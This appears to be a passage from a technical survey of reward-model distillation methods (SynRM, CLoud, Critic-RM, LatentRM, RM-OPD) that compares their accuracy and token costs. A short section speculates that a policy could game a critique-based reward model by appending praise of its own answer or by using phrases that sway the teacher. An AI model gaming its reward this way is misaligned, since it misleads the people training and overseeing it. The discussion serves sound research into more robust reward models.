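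Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), from the University of Oxford and the AI company Cohere, introduced the method in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*. Later papers call it SynRM.

### How SynRM works

1. Start with preference pairs that people have labelled.
2. Show the teacher a prompt and one of the two answers, and ask for a critique in one short paragraph that covers helpfulness and correctness. The teacher sees neither the other answer nor the label.
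3. Append the critique to the answer, after a short line of text that introduces it. Do the same for the other answer.
4. Train a scalar reward model on the two longer texts. Ye and colleagues used the margin Bradley-Terry loss, with the margin taken from how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer.
5. To score a new answer later, have the same teacher write a critique of it first, then give the student the prompt, the answer and the critique.

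In one of their examples, a user asks for a card game for a birthday party. The chosen answer recommends Cards Against Humanity, and the rejected one suggests a scavenger hunt and a limbo competition. The teacher's critique of the first answer praises the game but warns that some of its content may offend. Its critique of the second points out that neither activity is a card game. The student scores the chosen answer 0.57 and the rejected one 0.23. Both critiques contain a complaint, and the student learns from the human labels how to judge which is worse, so the critiques supplement human labelling here but don't replace it.

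Critique writers also differ in how harsh they are. In one example, the annotator preferred a list of uses for a paperclip to the alternative. GPT-4 Turbo's critique described the list as lacking depth and creativity, while the critique from Cohere's Command R+ described it as creative and practical. A student trained on GPT-4 Turbo's critiques might therefore overrate responses that Command R+ had reviewed. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using the same critique writer for training and testing in every experiment.

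### Teacher calls during reinforcement learning

Step 5 is the main drawback of the method. Training the reward model on 10,000 pairs takes 20,000 critiques, which is manageable, but reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers, and each one needs its own critique. With the GRPO settings that Zhou and colleagues use for policy training, each training step samples eight answers to each of 256 prompts, or 2,048 answers. Ten training steps would need about as many critiques as the reward model's whole training set. Those settings make ten passes through the prompts, which would take 800,000 critiques for 10,000 prompts.

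SynRM needs eight calls for a group of eight answers, while a pairwise judge needs 28. But a judge that scores answers one at a time also needs only eight, and each of its replies can be a single number. The paperclip critiques run to about 60 words from Command R+ and 120 from GPT-4 Turbo. The student's small size saves little compute when a much larger model has to write a paragraph before every score, and the policy's training has to wait for those paragraphs.

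### What the critiques added

Ye and colleagues trained their students on 5,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with two candidate answers and a preference from one human annotator. They tried six critique writers and three starting models for the student. Two, LLaMA2-7B and Command-35B, were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The third, Command R, is Command-35B after further training, including on preferences.

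The table below gives the share of all 2,985 RewardBench items that each student got right, calculated from the paper's section scores. This share gives larger sections more weight, so it isn't comparable with the averages Zhou and colleagues report.

| Critiques from | LLaMA2-7B base | Command-35B base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 62.9 | 77.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 44.6 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
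| Command R | 55.8 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 59.7 | 63.4 | 70.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 58.9 | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| Command R+ | 61.4 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.1 | 74.7 | 77.2 |

Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo helped both base models most. Ye and colleagues report gains of 16 percentage points for LLaMA2-7B and 14 for Command-35B, but the gains calculated from their section scores are smaller. They are about 12 points for both models if every item counts equally, or 8 points for LLaMA2-7B and 12 for Command-35B if every section counts equally. Either way, this is a large improvement from 5,000 pairs.

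Bad critiques can lower the student's accuracy. The LLaMA2-7B student lost almost nine points when given critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat and ended up below the 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues also rated the critiques automatically, using GPT-4's as the reference. By that measure, about 63% of what LLaMA2-7B-Chat wrote was accurate, compared with 77% for Command R+. These ratings are only a rough guide to choosing a model to write critiques. Mixtral had the best overall rating of the five models assessed this way, but its critiques added only half a point to the Command-35B student's accuracy.

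The Command R results are more worrying for anyone who wants to use the method today, because developers usually start from a model that already follows instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques barely changed its score, and critiques from the other five models lowered it by 4 to 12 points. Scores on Safety and Reasoning fell with all six. On Chat Hard, the section with trick questions, critiques from four of the six helped, and GPT-4 Turbo's raised accuracy from 73.9% to 82.5%.

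Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had less to gain because it had already learned from many preferences. That would explain why critiques didn't help, but not why they lowered its score. The score probably fell because the student learned to follow critiques that were less reliable than its own judgement. On Reasoning, it scored 90.3% without critiques and 72.8% with critiques from Command R+.

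### How many ordinary pairs a critique is worth

The paper's best-known claim is that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. The claim comes from a second experiment, in which Ye and colleagues trained Command-35B students without critiques on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs. Even the student trained on 200,000 pairs scored lower on RewardBench than the one trained with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques on 5,000, a fortieth as many. They then worked out how many pairs without critiques it took to match the other critique writers.

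| Critiques on 5,000 pairs from | Plain pairs with the same score | Plain pairs per pair with critiques | Plain pairs per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 | more than 20 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 | 9 |
| Command R or LLaMA2-70B-Chat | about 62,000 | 12 | 6 |

The last column is included because each pair comes with two critiques. As the paper's conclusion correctly states, a pair with its critiques is worth 40 plain pairs, so a single critique is worth about 20. The calculation also leaves out the critiques needed for scoring. Testing on RewardBench alone took 5,970 critiques, in addition to the 10,000 used in training.

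The exchange rate is high partly because the student learned so little from the plain pairs. Going from 5,000 pairs to about 62,000 raised its score by only four points, from 62.9 to 66.9, and the next 28,000 pairs added about two. When the curve is this flat, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a very large number of pairs. Chance can move a score at this level by about 0.9 points, equivalent to some 12,000 pairs on that part of the curve. The labels were probably noisy, since a single annotator judged each pair and 86.6% of the preferences were only "slightly better". With cleaner labels, the plain student might have improved faster, which would have made the critiques look less valuable.

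The average also hides a strange result on Chat, the section with ordinary conversation. Of the 21 students trained on 5,000 pairs, 20 scored below 40% on it, so they mostly preferred the wrong answer. Only the LLaMA2-7B student with critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat did better, at 56.7%. Doubling the data to 10,000 pairs raised accuracy on Chat to 91%, a far larger gain than critiques from any model produced. Accuracy on Chat Hard fell as the training set grew, though it fell less with critiques. One possible reason is that the students preferred plain answers at first and polished ones later, but Ye and colleagues don't investigate this. The two sides of the 40-to-1 exchange also have different strengths. The student with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored 85.3% on Reasoning but only 38.3% on Chat.

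The benefit also shrinks with more data. When Ye and colleagues added critiques from Command R+ to larger training sets, the overall advantage disappeared by about 200,000 pairs, although some remained on Chat Hard. They suggest that better critiques would still help at that scale, but they used GPT-4 Turbo's critiques only with 5,000 pairs, so this is still a guess.

For distillation, the shrinking benefit of critiques matters more than how many labelled pairs each critique is worth, because labels from a teacher are easy to get. With the 800,000 calls in the reinforcement learning example, the teacher could instead label 800,000 pairs once, to train a student that then works without it.

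### Whether this is more than knowledge transfer

The critiques might simply leak the teacher's verdict to the student. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score each RewardBench answer directly, from 0 to 10. They treat the accuracy of these scores as an upper bound on what a student could learn from Command R+ by distillation. If a student that reads Command R+'s critiques does better than this, the critiques must be adding something else. The students in the table started from Command-35B.

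| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ as judge, score only | 54.6 | 27.7 | 67.1 | 6.7 |
| Command R+ as judge, critique first | 56.7 | 36.4 | 72.9 | 36.9 |
| Student without critiques | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| Student with Command R+ critiques | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 |

The student is far ahead on Chat Hard and Reasoning. Command R+'s 6.7% is far below the 50% that guessing would give because the model often gave both answers the same score, and the researchers counted every tie as a miss. A student's scores have many decimal places, so they almost never tie.

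Ties explain at most part of the student's lead over the judge on Reasoning. Even if all the judge's misses had been ties worth half a point each, the judge would have scored only 53%, or 68% when it wrote a critique first, which is still below the student's score.

The bigger problem is that the student without critiques also beats the judge on both sections. That student had learned from 5,000 human labels that Command R+ had not seen, so the judge's accuracy was not an upper bound on the student's. It is more useful to compare the two students, which shows that critiques added nearly 10 points on Reasoning, about 6 on Chat and about 2 on each of the other sections. All of these gains could be knowledge transfer, since Command R+ examined every test answer before the student scored it.

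The judge's own improvement is better evidence for Ye and colleagues. Writing a critique first raised its accuracy in all four sections, with no second model for it to learn from. Some of the rise on Reasoning comes from breaking ties, but the improvement still suggests that written analysis brings out something a bare score misses. This supports letting a judge write before it scores, but doesn't show that a separate student should do the scoring.

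The study by Zhou and colleagues makes the case for a separate student look even weaker. Both teachers, used as judges, were more accurate on RewardBench than the students given their critiques, though one was only barely ahead. Each judging call included both answers, which probably made ties less common.

A developer who has to call the teacher for every answer anyway could therefore ask it for a score. The best reason to use a student as well is again that it can break ties. If the teacher gives all eight answers in a GRPO group a 7, none of them is above or below average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A student trained on human preferences can give the eight answers different scores even when their critiques are similar. Nobody seems to have tested whether SynRM's small score differences reflect real differences in quality.

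### Later work and the missing policy

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, published at the NAACL conference, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2025) trained no policy with their reward models. They defended this by citing research in which more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but the benchmark results above showed that this link is fairly weak. They also acknowledged that they did not study critiques of the policy's own answers, the kind that reinforcement learning would need.

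SynRM might also give a policy new ways to exploit the reward model. The student reads the answer and critique as one text, so a policy could learn to end its answers with praise for the answer. It could also learn which phrases make the teacher write a more favorable critique. These exploits may not occur, but testing accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't rule them out.

The re-implementation by Zhou and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication. They used nearly the same instructions for the critiques, but with newer teachers and a smaller student. SynRM beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss on RewardBench with both teachers. Their student already followed instructions before training, so the poor results with Command R don't apply to every model of that kind. But their reinforcement learning experiments cover only the plain loss and RM-Distiller, which leaves SynRM untested as a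 reward for training a policy.

In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) raise two objections to this approach. Critiques from a strong teacher are expensive to collect at scale, and a developer whose own model is already the strongest has no better teacher to use. They instead propose a reward model that writes its own critiques.

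## Teaching the student to write critiques or verdicts itself

A student that writes its own critiques needs the teacher only during training. To score an answer, it first writes a short critique, then uses that text as extra input for the score or verdict. This saves the developer the cost of a teacher call for each answer, but the student has to generate text every time, which an ordinary scalar model doesn't do. The student also has to find errors without the teacher's help, so any benefit from the critique must come from what the student learned in training or from writing out an analysis before judging.

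### How CLoud trains a writer and a scorer together

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLoud, a method that keeps the language model's word-predicting layer and adds a scoring layer beside it. Training has four steps.

1. Give the teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a prompt and two answers. It picks the better answer and writes a critique of each one, going through the correct and incorrect parts step by step.
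2. Fine-tune the student to write these critiques, with the same kind of log-likelihood loss that RM-Distiller applies to the teacher's answers.
3. Have the fine-tuned student write a new critique of every answer in the dataset, and use these in place of the teacher's.
4. Add the scoring layer and train the student on the prompts, the answers and its own critiques.

The loss in step 4 is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × critique loss

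where the critique loss is the log-likelihood loss from step 2, now applied to the student's own critiques, and λ is a weight that the researchers tune. Without the second term, the student could forget how to write critiques while it learns to score.

Step 3 replaces the critiques of a 405-billion-parameter model with the student's worse ones because the scoring layer will read only the student's critiques after training. Suppose the teacher almost always flags an answer about Schrödinger's cat that uses "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A scoring layer trained on the teacher's critiques learns that an answer the critique doesn't fault is almost certainly right. The student misses more errors, and when it praises a wrong answer, this scoring layer gives a high score. If the layer is trained on the student's critiques instead, its training data includes praise for wrong answers,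 so it can learn to give praise less weight.

Ankner and colleagues tested this by also training the scoring layer on the teacher's critiques. The table compares both versions with a plain scalar model, in percentage points. The rows for the teacher's critiques combine two differences that the paper reports separately.

| Change from a plain scalar model | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
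| RewardBench, scorer trained on the student's critiques | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| RewardBench, scorer trained on the teacher's critiques | −0.95 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, student's critiques | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, teacher's critiques | −1.47 | −0.67 |

Without step 3, the smaller student loses all of its advantage on RewardBench, and both students do worse than a plain scalar model at picking the best of 16 answers. The larger student keeps about half of its RewardBench gain, perhaps because its critiques are closer to the teacher's.

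### How much of CLoud's gain comes from the critiques

CLoud's RewardBench gains are far too large to be chance, and they appear in all four sections. On Chat and Safety, the 8B CLoud student even beat the plain 70B model. The cause is less certain, because CLoud differs from the plain model in two ways. It reads a critique before scoring, and it learns to write the teacher's text, which may preserve general language ability, as RM-Distiller's text terms are meant to do. A student that trains on critiques but scores without writing one would separate the two effects.

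CLoud's students also started from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In the SynRM experiments, base models gained most from critiques, while a model with further training mostly got worse. CLoud's gains might therefore be smaller for a developer who starts from an instruction-following model. CLoud scored poorly when Zhou and colleagues retrained it on the data they used for other methods.

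For the best-of-N test, Ankner and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write up to 16 answers to each of 500 difficult prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark. The reward model picked one answer per prompt, and a judge compared it with an answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. CLoud's win rate was one or two points higher than the plain scalar model's, a modest gain next to those on RewardBench. The judge was Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which had also labelled the training pairs and written the training critiques. Both reward models learned from its labels, but only CLoud was trained on its critiques, so part of CLoud's small lead may come from predicting this judge's preferences better.

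A student that writes critiques can also write several for the same answer and average the resulting scores. Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques raised accuracy on the Reasoning section by up to 0.70 points for the 8B student and 0.49 for the 70B student. It did not help on the other three sections or in the best-of-N test. Within Reasoning, accuracy improved steadily with more critiques only for answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, it fell beyond eight critiques. Averaging reduces random differences between critiques, but it doesn't help if the student overlooks the same mistake in a long proof every time.

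### Critic-RM: critiques without a stronger teacher

CLoud needs a teacher that writes better critiques than the student. Yu and colleagues proposed Critic-RM for developers who don't have such a teacher. It uses the student's starting model to write the critiques and preference labels to select among them.

The starting model reads one answer at a time and writes several candidate critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. A pair of answers stays in the training set only if the chosen answer has a higher average score than the rejected one. For example, a pair stays if the chosen answer gets scores of 8, 6, 7 and 9, which average 7.5, and the rejected answer gets 7, 5, 8 and 6, which average 6.5.

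In this example, the filter doesn't remove the critique that gave the rejected answer an 8. Critic-RM therefore refines the critiques in one of two ways. In the first, the model summarises all the critiques of an answer, which should keep the points they share and drop isolated mistakes. In the second, it rates each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the best few. The model checks its own work in both cases, so neither method will reliably catch an error that the model makes consistently.

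The labels come mostly from people, but for mathematics, Yu and colleagues generated solutions with two Llama models and treated those with the correct final answer as chosen. The filter removes pairs on which the model disagrees with the label. This discards some wrong labels, but it also discards pairs that the model misjudges, so the student never trains on the cases where it has the most to learn.

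Joint training then combines the critique loss and the Bradley-Terry loss, but changes their weights over time:

loss = w × critique loss + (1 − w) × Bradley-Terry loss

The weight w stays at 1 for all but the last pass through the data, so the student first learns only to write critiques. During the last pass, w falls steadily and the student learns to score. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because a student benefits from seeing many different critiques of the same answer, but reward models tend to overfit if they train on the same preferences more than once.

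Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language-model judges. Its critiques also helped models correct faulty reasoning, raising reasoning accuracy by 2.5% to 3.2%. The gains are similar in size to CLoud's, which suggests that a student can benefit from writing critiques even without examples from a stronger model, but the two sets of results can't be compared directly because the data and starting models differ.

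### LatentRM: rewarding critiques that help the scorer

CLoud trains the student to write critiques like the teacher's, and Critic-RM trains it on critiques that agree with the labels. Neither method checks whether a critique helps the scoring layer. For example, a long, accurate critique of tone may not help it separate two answers that differ in one physics term.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentRM, which needs only preference labels. It consists of two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model, a writer and a scorer. The writer reads a prompt with all its candidate answers, sets out criteria, assesses each answer and gives each a written score. The scorer reads all of this and outputs its own number for each answer just before the written score. Only the scorer's numbers are used as the reward.

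Lee and colleagues treat the written reasoning as a latent variable, meaning something that influences the outcome but that the training data doesn't record. The data contains the prompt, the answers and the correct ranking, but no correct critique. The natural aim is to maximise the probability of the correct ranking, averaged over all the critiques that the writer might produce. Since that is hard to optimise directly, LatentRM maximises a simpler quantity:

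objective = average over critiques of log P(correct ranking | answers, critique)

Suppose the writer produces two critiques of a pair equally often. Given one critique, the scorer assigns the correct ranking a probability of 0.9, and given the other, 0.5. The average probability is 0.7, and its logarithm is −0.36. The average of the two logarithms is −0.40. The average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, so raising the former raises a lower bound on the latter.

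The standard approach adds a model that writes critiques after seeing the correct ranking. Lee and colleagues left this model out because it would be expensive and could learn to invent a justification for any label.

The scorer trains on the objective in the ordinary way. For two answers, this objective is the Bradley-Terry loss. The writer trains by reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the scorer's probability as its reward. It writes eight critiques for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The example below uses four critiques.

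| Scorer's probability for the correct ranking | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.41 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | +0.29 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.69 |

LatentRM gives a higher reward to a critique that leaves the scorer more certain. A reward based only on whether the verdict is correct would be the same for the first three critiques, since each leads to the right ranking.

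Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with several models trained on the same 43,201 examples. One of them, the multitask model, has the same two parts as LatentRM, but its training rewards the writer for putting its own written scores in the right order. Their tests included PPE Correctness, a benchmark of difficult questions in areas such as mathematics, science and code.

| | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness |
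|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.7 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Generative, before training | 77.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Generative, after reinforcement learning | 81.3 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 81.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

Writing before scoring makes a large difference. It also reduces the bias towards elaborate answers. The gap between easy and hard cases falls from 25 points for the scalar model to about 2 for the two models with both a writer and a scorer. The shared objective adds much less. LatentRM beats the multitask model by 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness, and with one training run per method, the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance.

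The results also favour a numerical scorer over a written score. In a separate test, a scorer that read the same text as a generative model ranked answers much more accurately than the generative model's own written scores did. When LatentRM's written scores ranked answers in the wrong order, its scorer often still got the order right.

The writing did not always help. On held-out safety pairs from the training datasets, the plain scalar model had an accuracy of about 96.5% (calculated from its rank correlation), compared with 92.5% for LatentRM. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because most of the optimisation effort went to general conversation and mathematics, which made up 70% of the training data.

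### Students that give a written verdict

A fully generative student has no scoring layer and gives only a written verdict. Developers can train it by imitation, by reinforcement learning on its verdicts, or by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades text the student wrote.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Teacher | On every token | Finished judgements |
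| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | Student | One reward per judgement | A label for each pair, if people haven't labelled it |
| On-policy distillation | Student | On every token | Probabilities for the student's tokens |

The simplest method is imitation, in which the teacher writes a judgement and the student learns to predict it token by token, as in step 2 of CLoud. This works even with a closed teacher. However, the student trains only on sentences the teacher would write. If it later starts a judgement with an opening that the teacher's text rarely covers, such as "the answer correctly identifies entanglement", it has had little training in recovering from it.

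Imitating a teacher's general reasoning may still be a useful start. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) evaluated two 7-billion-parameter models as judges before any reward-model training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had been trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 82.5% on RM-Bench's mathematics section, compared with 60.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On safety, the distilled model scored lower, at 78.3% compared with 85.1%. The models differ in other ways too, so imitation may not fully explain these gaps.

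### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

RM-R1 (2026) trains the student with reinforcement learning on its verdicts. The student writes evaluation criteria, judges the two answers against them and names a winner. GRPO then reinforces the judgements that agree with the preference label. Because the student learns from its own text, no one has to supply reference judgements.

The reward depends only on the student's final verdict, which is one of two letters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a student can therefore pick the right answer after an unreliable critique, and that training then reinforces the critique too. A faulty critique of two answers reaches the right verdict about half the time, whereas a wrong derivation in mathematics rarely ends in the right number.

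Lucky critiques should matter less than this suggests, since over many pairs their wording will be penalised about as often as it is rewarded. Shortcuts are more dangerous. If the longer answer is better in 60% of the training pairs, a critique that praises length will be right more often than not, and GRPO will keep reinforcing it. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning raised the generative model's score on RM-Bench by 3.5 points but lowered its score on PPE Correctness by 3.2. This shows how training on outcomes can fail to generalise, although the model was rewarded for ranking answers correctly rather than for a single verdict.

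RM-NLHF (Li and colleagues, January 2026) tries to reward the reasoning too, by giving the student an additional reward when its critique resembles the one a person wrote. Human critiques are scarce, so a second model learns to predict this reward for pairs that have only a label.

A single similarity score doesn't tell the student what its critique got wrong. EnGRICH, Li and colleagues' own method, turns each human critique into a checklist of key points. A verifier then marks whether the student's critique covers each point correctly, misses it or gets it wrong. With *m* correct points, *u* missing and *e* wrong, the critique's score is

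score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers two of four points correctly and misses the other two scores 0.67. If it gets the other two wrong instead, it scores 0.50, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. The score adds to the reward only if the verdict is correct, which prevents the student from earning rewards for plausible critiques that reach the wrong verdict.

The checklist also helps when every judgement in a group is wrong, which would otherwise leave GRPO without a learning signal. EnGRICH shows the student the checklist and the marks for one failed critique, without revealing the right answer, and lets it try again. If the new critique reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the failed one in the group.

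Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs, and Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, turned the critiques into checklists. A model trained on these examples then wrote checklists for the other pairs. Their method, EnGRICH, beat both plain GRPO and their re-implementation of RM-NLHF on seven benchmarks. A teacher's critiques could probably replace the human ones, which would make this full distillation. However, the teacher's mistakes would end up in the checklists.

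### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines the student's own text from reinforcement learning with the token-by-token feedback of imitation. In RM-OPD, the student writes a complete judgement of two answers. The teacher then reads it and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the token that the student wrote. The feedback for that token is

feedback = log P_teacher − log P_student

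Suppose the student writes that the answer is "correct", and that it gave this word a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.15. The feedback is log(0.15/0.6), or −1.39, so training makes the word less likely at that point. If the student had written "wrong", with probabilities of 0.3 from the student and 0.8 from the teacher, the feedback would have been log(0.8/0.3), or +0.98. This feedback can single out the sentence where the analysis goes wrong, whereas a verdict reward would treat every word in the judgement the same.

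Averaged over the student's possible tokens, the negative of this feedback is a KL divergence with the two models swapped:

reverse KL = sum over all tokens of P_student × log(P_student / P_teacher)

In the earlier "superposition" example, the KL term was about 0.24. Reverse KL is about 0.32, and the largest contribution comes from tokens that together get a probability of 0.4 from the student but only 0.1 from the teacher. Reverse KL therefore mainly discourages the student from writing things the teacher is unlikely to write.

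The teacher only reads the student's text, which is much faster than writing its own because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. But the method has the same requirements as RM-Distiller's KL term, and these usually rule out closed models. The feedback may also be less reliable after the student writes a strange sentence, since the teacher is judging the continuation of a text it would be unlikely to write.

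The teachers in RM-OPD are the same size as the student. Su and colleagues trained three specialists from the student's 7-billion-parameter starting model, each by GRPO on one subject: mathematics, code or safety. They kept the subjects separate because mixing them had caused interference. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, a student scored 96.4% on RewardBench's mathematics items. Adding code to the training data lowered the score to 94.0%, and adding safety as well lowered it to 92.6%. In RM-OPD, each specialist grades the student's judgements on its own subject.

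The table shows Su and colleagues' results. Each score is an average over whichever of the safety, mathematics and code sections they used from that benchmark, so it is not a full benchmark score. JudgeBench is a test set for language-model judges.

| | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | | | |
| Before training | 65.1 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
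| RM-R1 | 69.0 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 61.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed subjects | 70.1 | 89.1 | 61.6 | 57.8 |
| RM-OPD | 71.6 | 91.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| **From DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | | | | |
| Before training | 72.5 | 81.8 | 45.3 | 58.6 |
| RM-R1 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed subjects | 78.7 | 89.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| RM-OPD | 81.3 | 91.6 | 74.7 | 73.1 |
| **Another 7B model** | | | | |
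| RM-NLHF | 72.7 | 87.5 | 70.2 | 68.3 |

The fairest comparison is between RM-OPD and reinforcement learning on mixed subjects, because both use the same 74,000 pairs and the same starting models. RM-OPD scores 1.5 to 11.5 points higher across the four benchmarks. However, it requires four training runs instead of one, and Su and colleagues don't report how well mixed training would do with the same total computation.

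RM-R1 and RM-NLHF used other training data, so their rows are weak evidence about which method is better. Across all 16 subsets, RM-NLHF scores 71.8%, slightly above the Qwen-based RM-R1 at 71.2%. RM-OPD scores 75.4% with the Qwen starting model, not far ahead of RISE-Judge, an existing judge, at 74.1%.

The weight given to each subject in training affects the student's accuracy. Mathematics produced 63% of the tokens in the student's judgements, so it dominated training until Su and colleagues reweighted the subjects. Removing the reweighting lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety but barely changed it on mathematics. With reweighting, the DeepSeek-based student averaged 79.5% on 12 subsets, slightly above the specialists' 79.1%.

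The comparison does not include a student trained to imitate judgements written by the same three specialists, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from grading the student's own text and how much from learning from specialists. CLoud's experiment with the teacher's critiques is related evidence, but it tested which critiques a scoring layer should take as input, not how a student should learn to write them.

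### What a score costs in generated tokens

CLoud and Critic-RM write one critique per answer, LatentRM writes one text for a whole group of answers, and RM-OPD writes one judgement per pair. The table estimates the number of tokens needed to score the eight answers in a GRPO group. It assumes that a CLoud critique is 200 tokens, a little longer than the 120-word critiques GPT-4 Turbo wrote for SynRM. For LatentRM, it uses the limit of 8,192 tokens that Lee and colleagues set during training, so the real number is probably lower. The RM-OPD figures use the average lengths that Su and colleagues measured, with every answer compared with every other.

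| Student | Tokens per text | Texts for eight answers | Total tokens | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLoud, one critique | 200 | 8 | 1,600 | 200 |
| CLoud, 16 critiques | 200 | 128 | 25,600 | 3,200 |
| LatentRM | up to 8,192 | 1 | up to 8,192 | up to 1,024 |
| RM-OPD | 3,488 | 28 | 97,664 | 12,208 |
| RM-OPD, teachers given criteria | 4,395 | 28 | 123,060 | 15,383 |

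In Zhou and colleagues' policy training setup, each step has 256 such groups. If the policy's answers average 500 tokens, the policy generates about 1 million tokens per step. One CLoud critique per answer adds about 0.4 million tokens. The longer version of RM-OPD adds about 31.5 million, roughly 30 times as many as the policy generates.

A developer could compare seven of the answers with the eighth instead of comparing all pairs. This would cut the number of comparisons in RM-OPD to a quarter, but each of the seven would only win or lose, so GRPO could no longer distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

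An 8-billion-parameter CLoud student also needs only about a fiftieth of the computation that the 405-billion-parameter teacher would need to write a critique of the same length, because computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size.

The gains shrink as the student writes more. For the 8B CLoud student, the first critique comes with a gain of 4.65 points on RewardBench, while 15 more add at most 0.7 points, and only on Reasoning. In one variant of RM-OPD, the teachers see written criteria for each subject while they grade. The student doesn't see the criteria but learns to check more, which adds 907 tokens per judgement and 1.7 points of accuracy.

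Long judgements are more practical when the student writes them only once. Labelling 10,000 pairs with the longer version of RM-OPD would take about 44 million tokens, fewer than two steps of the reinforcement learning above would use. A developer could then train a scalar model on those labels with the basic pipeline, using the generative student as the teacher.

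## Using the teacher to write the response pairs

In the methods described so far, the teacher labels, scores or critiques answers that other models wrote. The basic pipeline pairs answers from two different models, so they usually differ in length, formatting and tone as well as in quality. The label doesn't show which of these differences made one answer better. If the better answers also tend to be longer, the student can rank most of its training pairs correctly by rewarding length. A developer can reduce this problem by having the teacher write one or both answers, which gives more control over how they differ.

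### What a student can learn from a pair

A simplified reward model shows why the choice of pairs matters. Suppose it measures several features of an answer, such as its length and the correctness of its physics, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Training on one pair with the Bradley-Terry loss then changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − sigmoid(d)) × (feature of the chosen answer − feature of the rejected answer)

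where d is the difference between the two scores, as before. The first factor is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order, and it is the same for every weight. If the chosen answer about Schrödinger's cat has the right physics and is also longer, training raises the weight on length along with the weight on physics. If both answers have the same length, the second factor is zero for length, so the pair teaches nothing about it. But such a pair doesn't remove a preference for length that the model learned elsewhere. That takes pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

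Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* for reward models that score image captions. When they trained one to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, it scored 36% on a benchmark, worse than guessing, because it had learned to recognise who wrote a caption instead of which caption was better. They got better results by changing a single fact in a caption, such as turning a red fence blue, and using the altered caption as the rejected one. With equal numbers of pairs, a reward model trained on these edits scored 3 to 5 points higher than one trained on a curated preference dataset. However, Li and colleagues trained only a small output layer on top of a frozen model, and a student with all its weights trained can make better use of curated pairs.

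*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a generative reward model that learns such a shortcut may also write plausible criteria to justify it.

### Contrasting prompts

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) uses two prompts to make the responses in each pair differ. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) ask a language model to continue a conversation twice, once with a note requesting a harmless response and once with a note requesting a harmful one. They label the response to the first prompt as the chosen one, based on the prompts alone, so nobody has to compare the two responses.

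The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the quality that the developer cares about and as little as possible in everything else. Yang and colleagues think the second requirement is often more important in practice, which is why many of their prompt pairs differ by only a word or short phrase. This reduces unwanted differences between the responses but doesn't remove them, since the model still writes each response from scratch.

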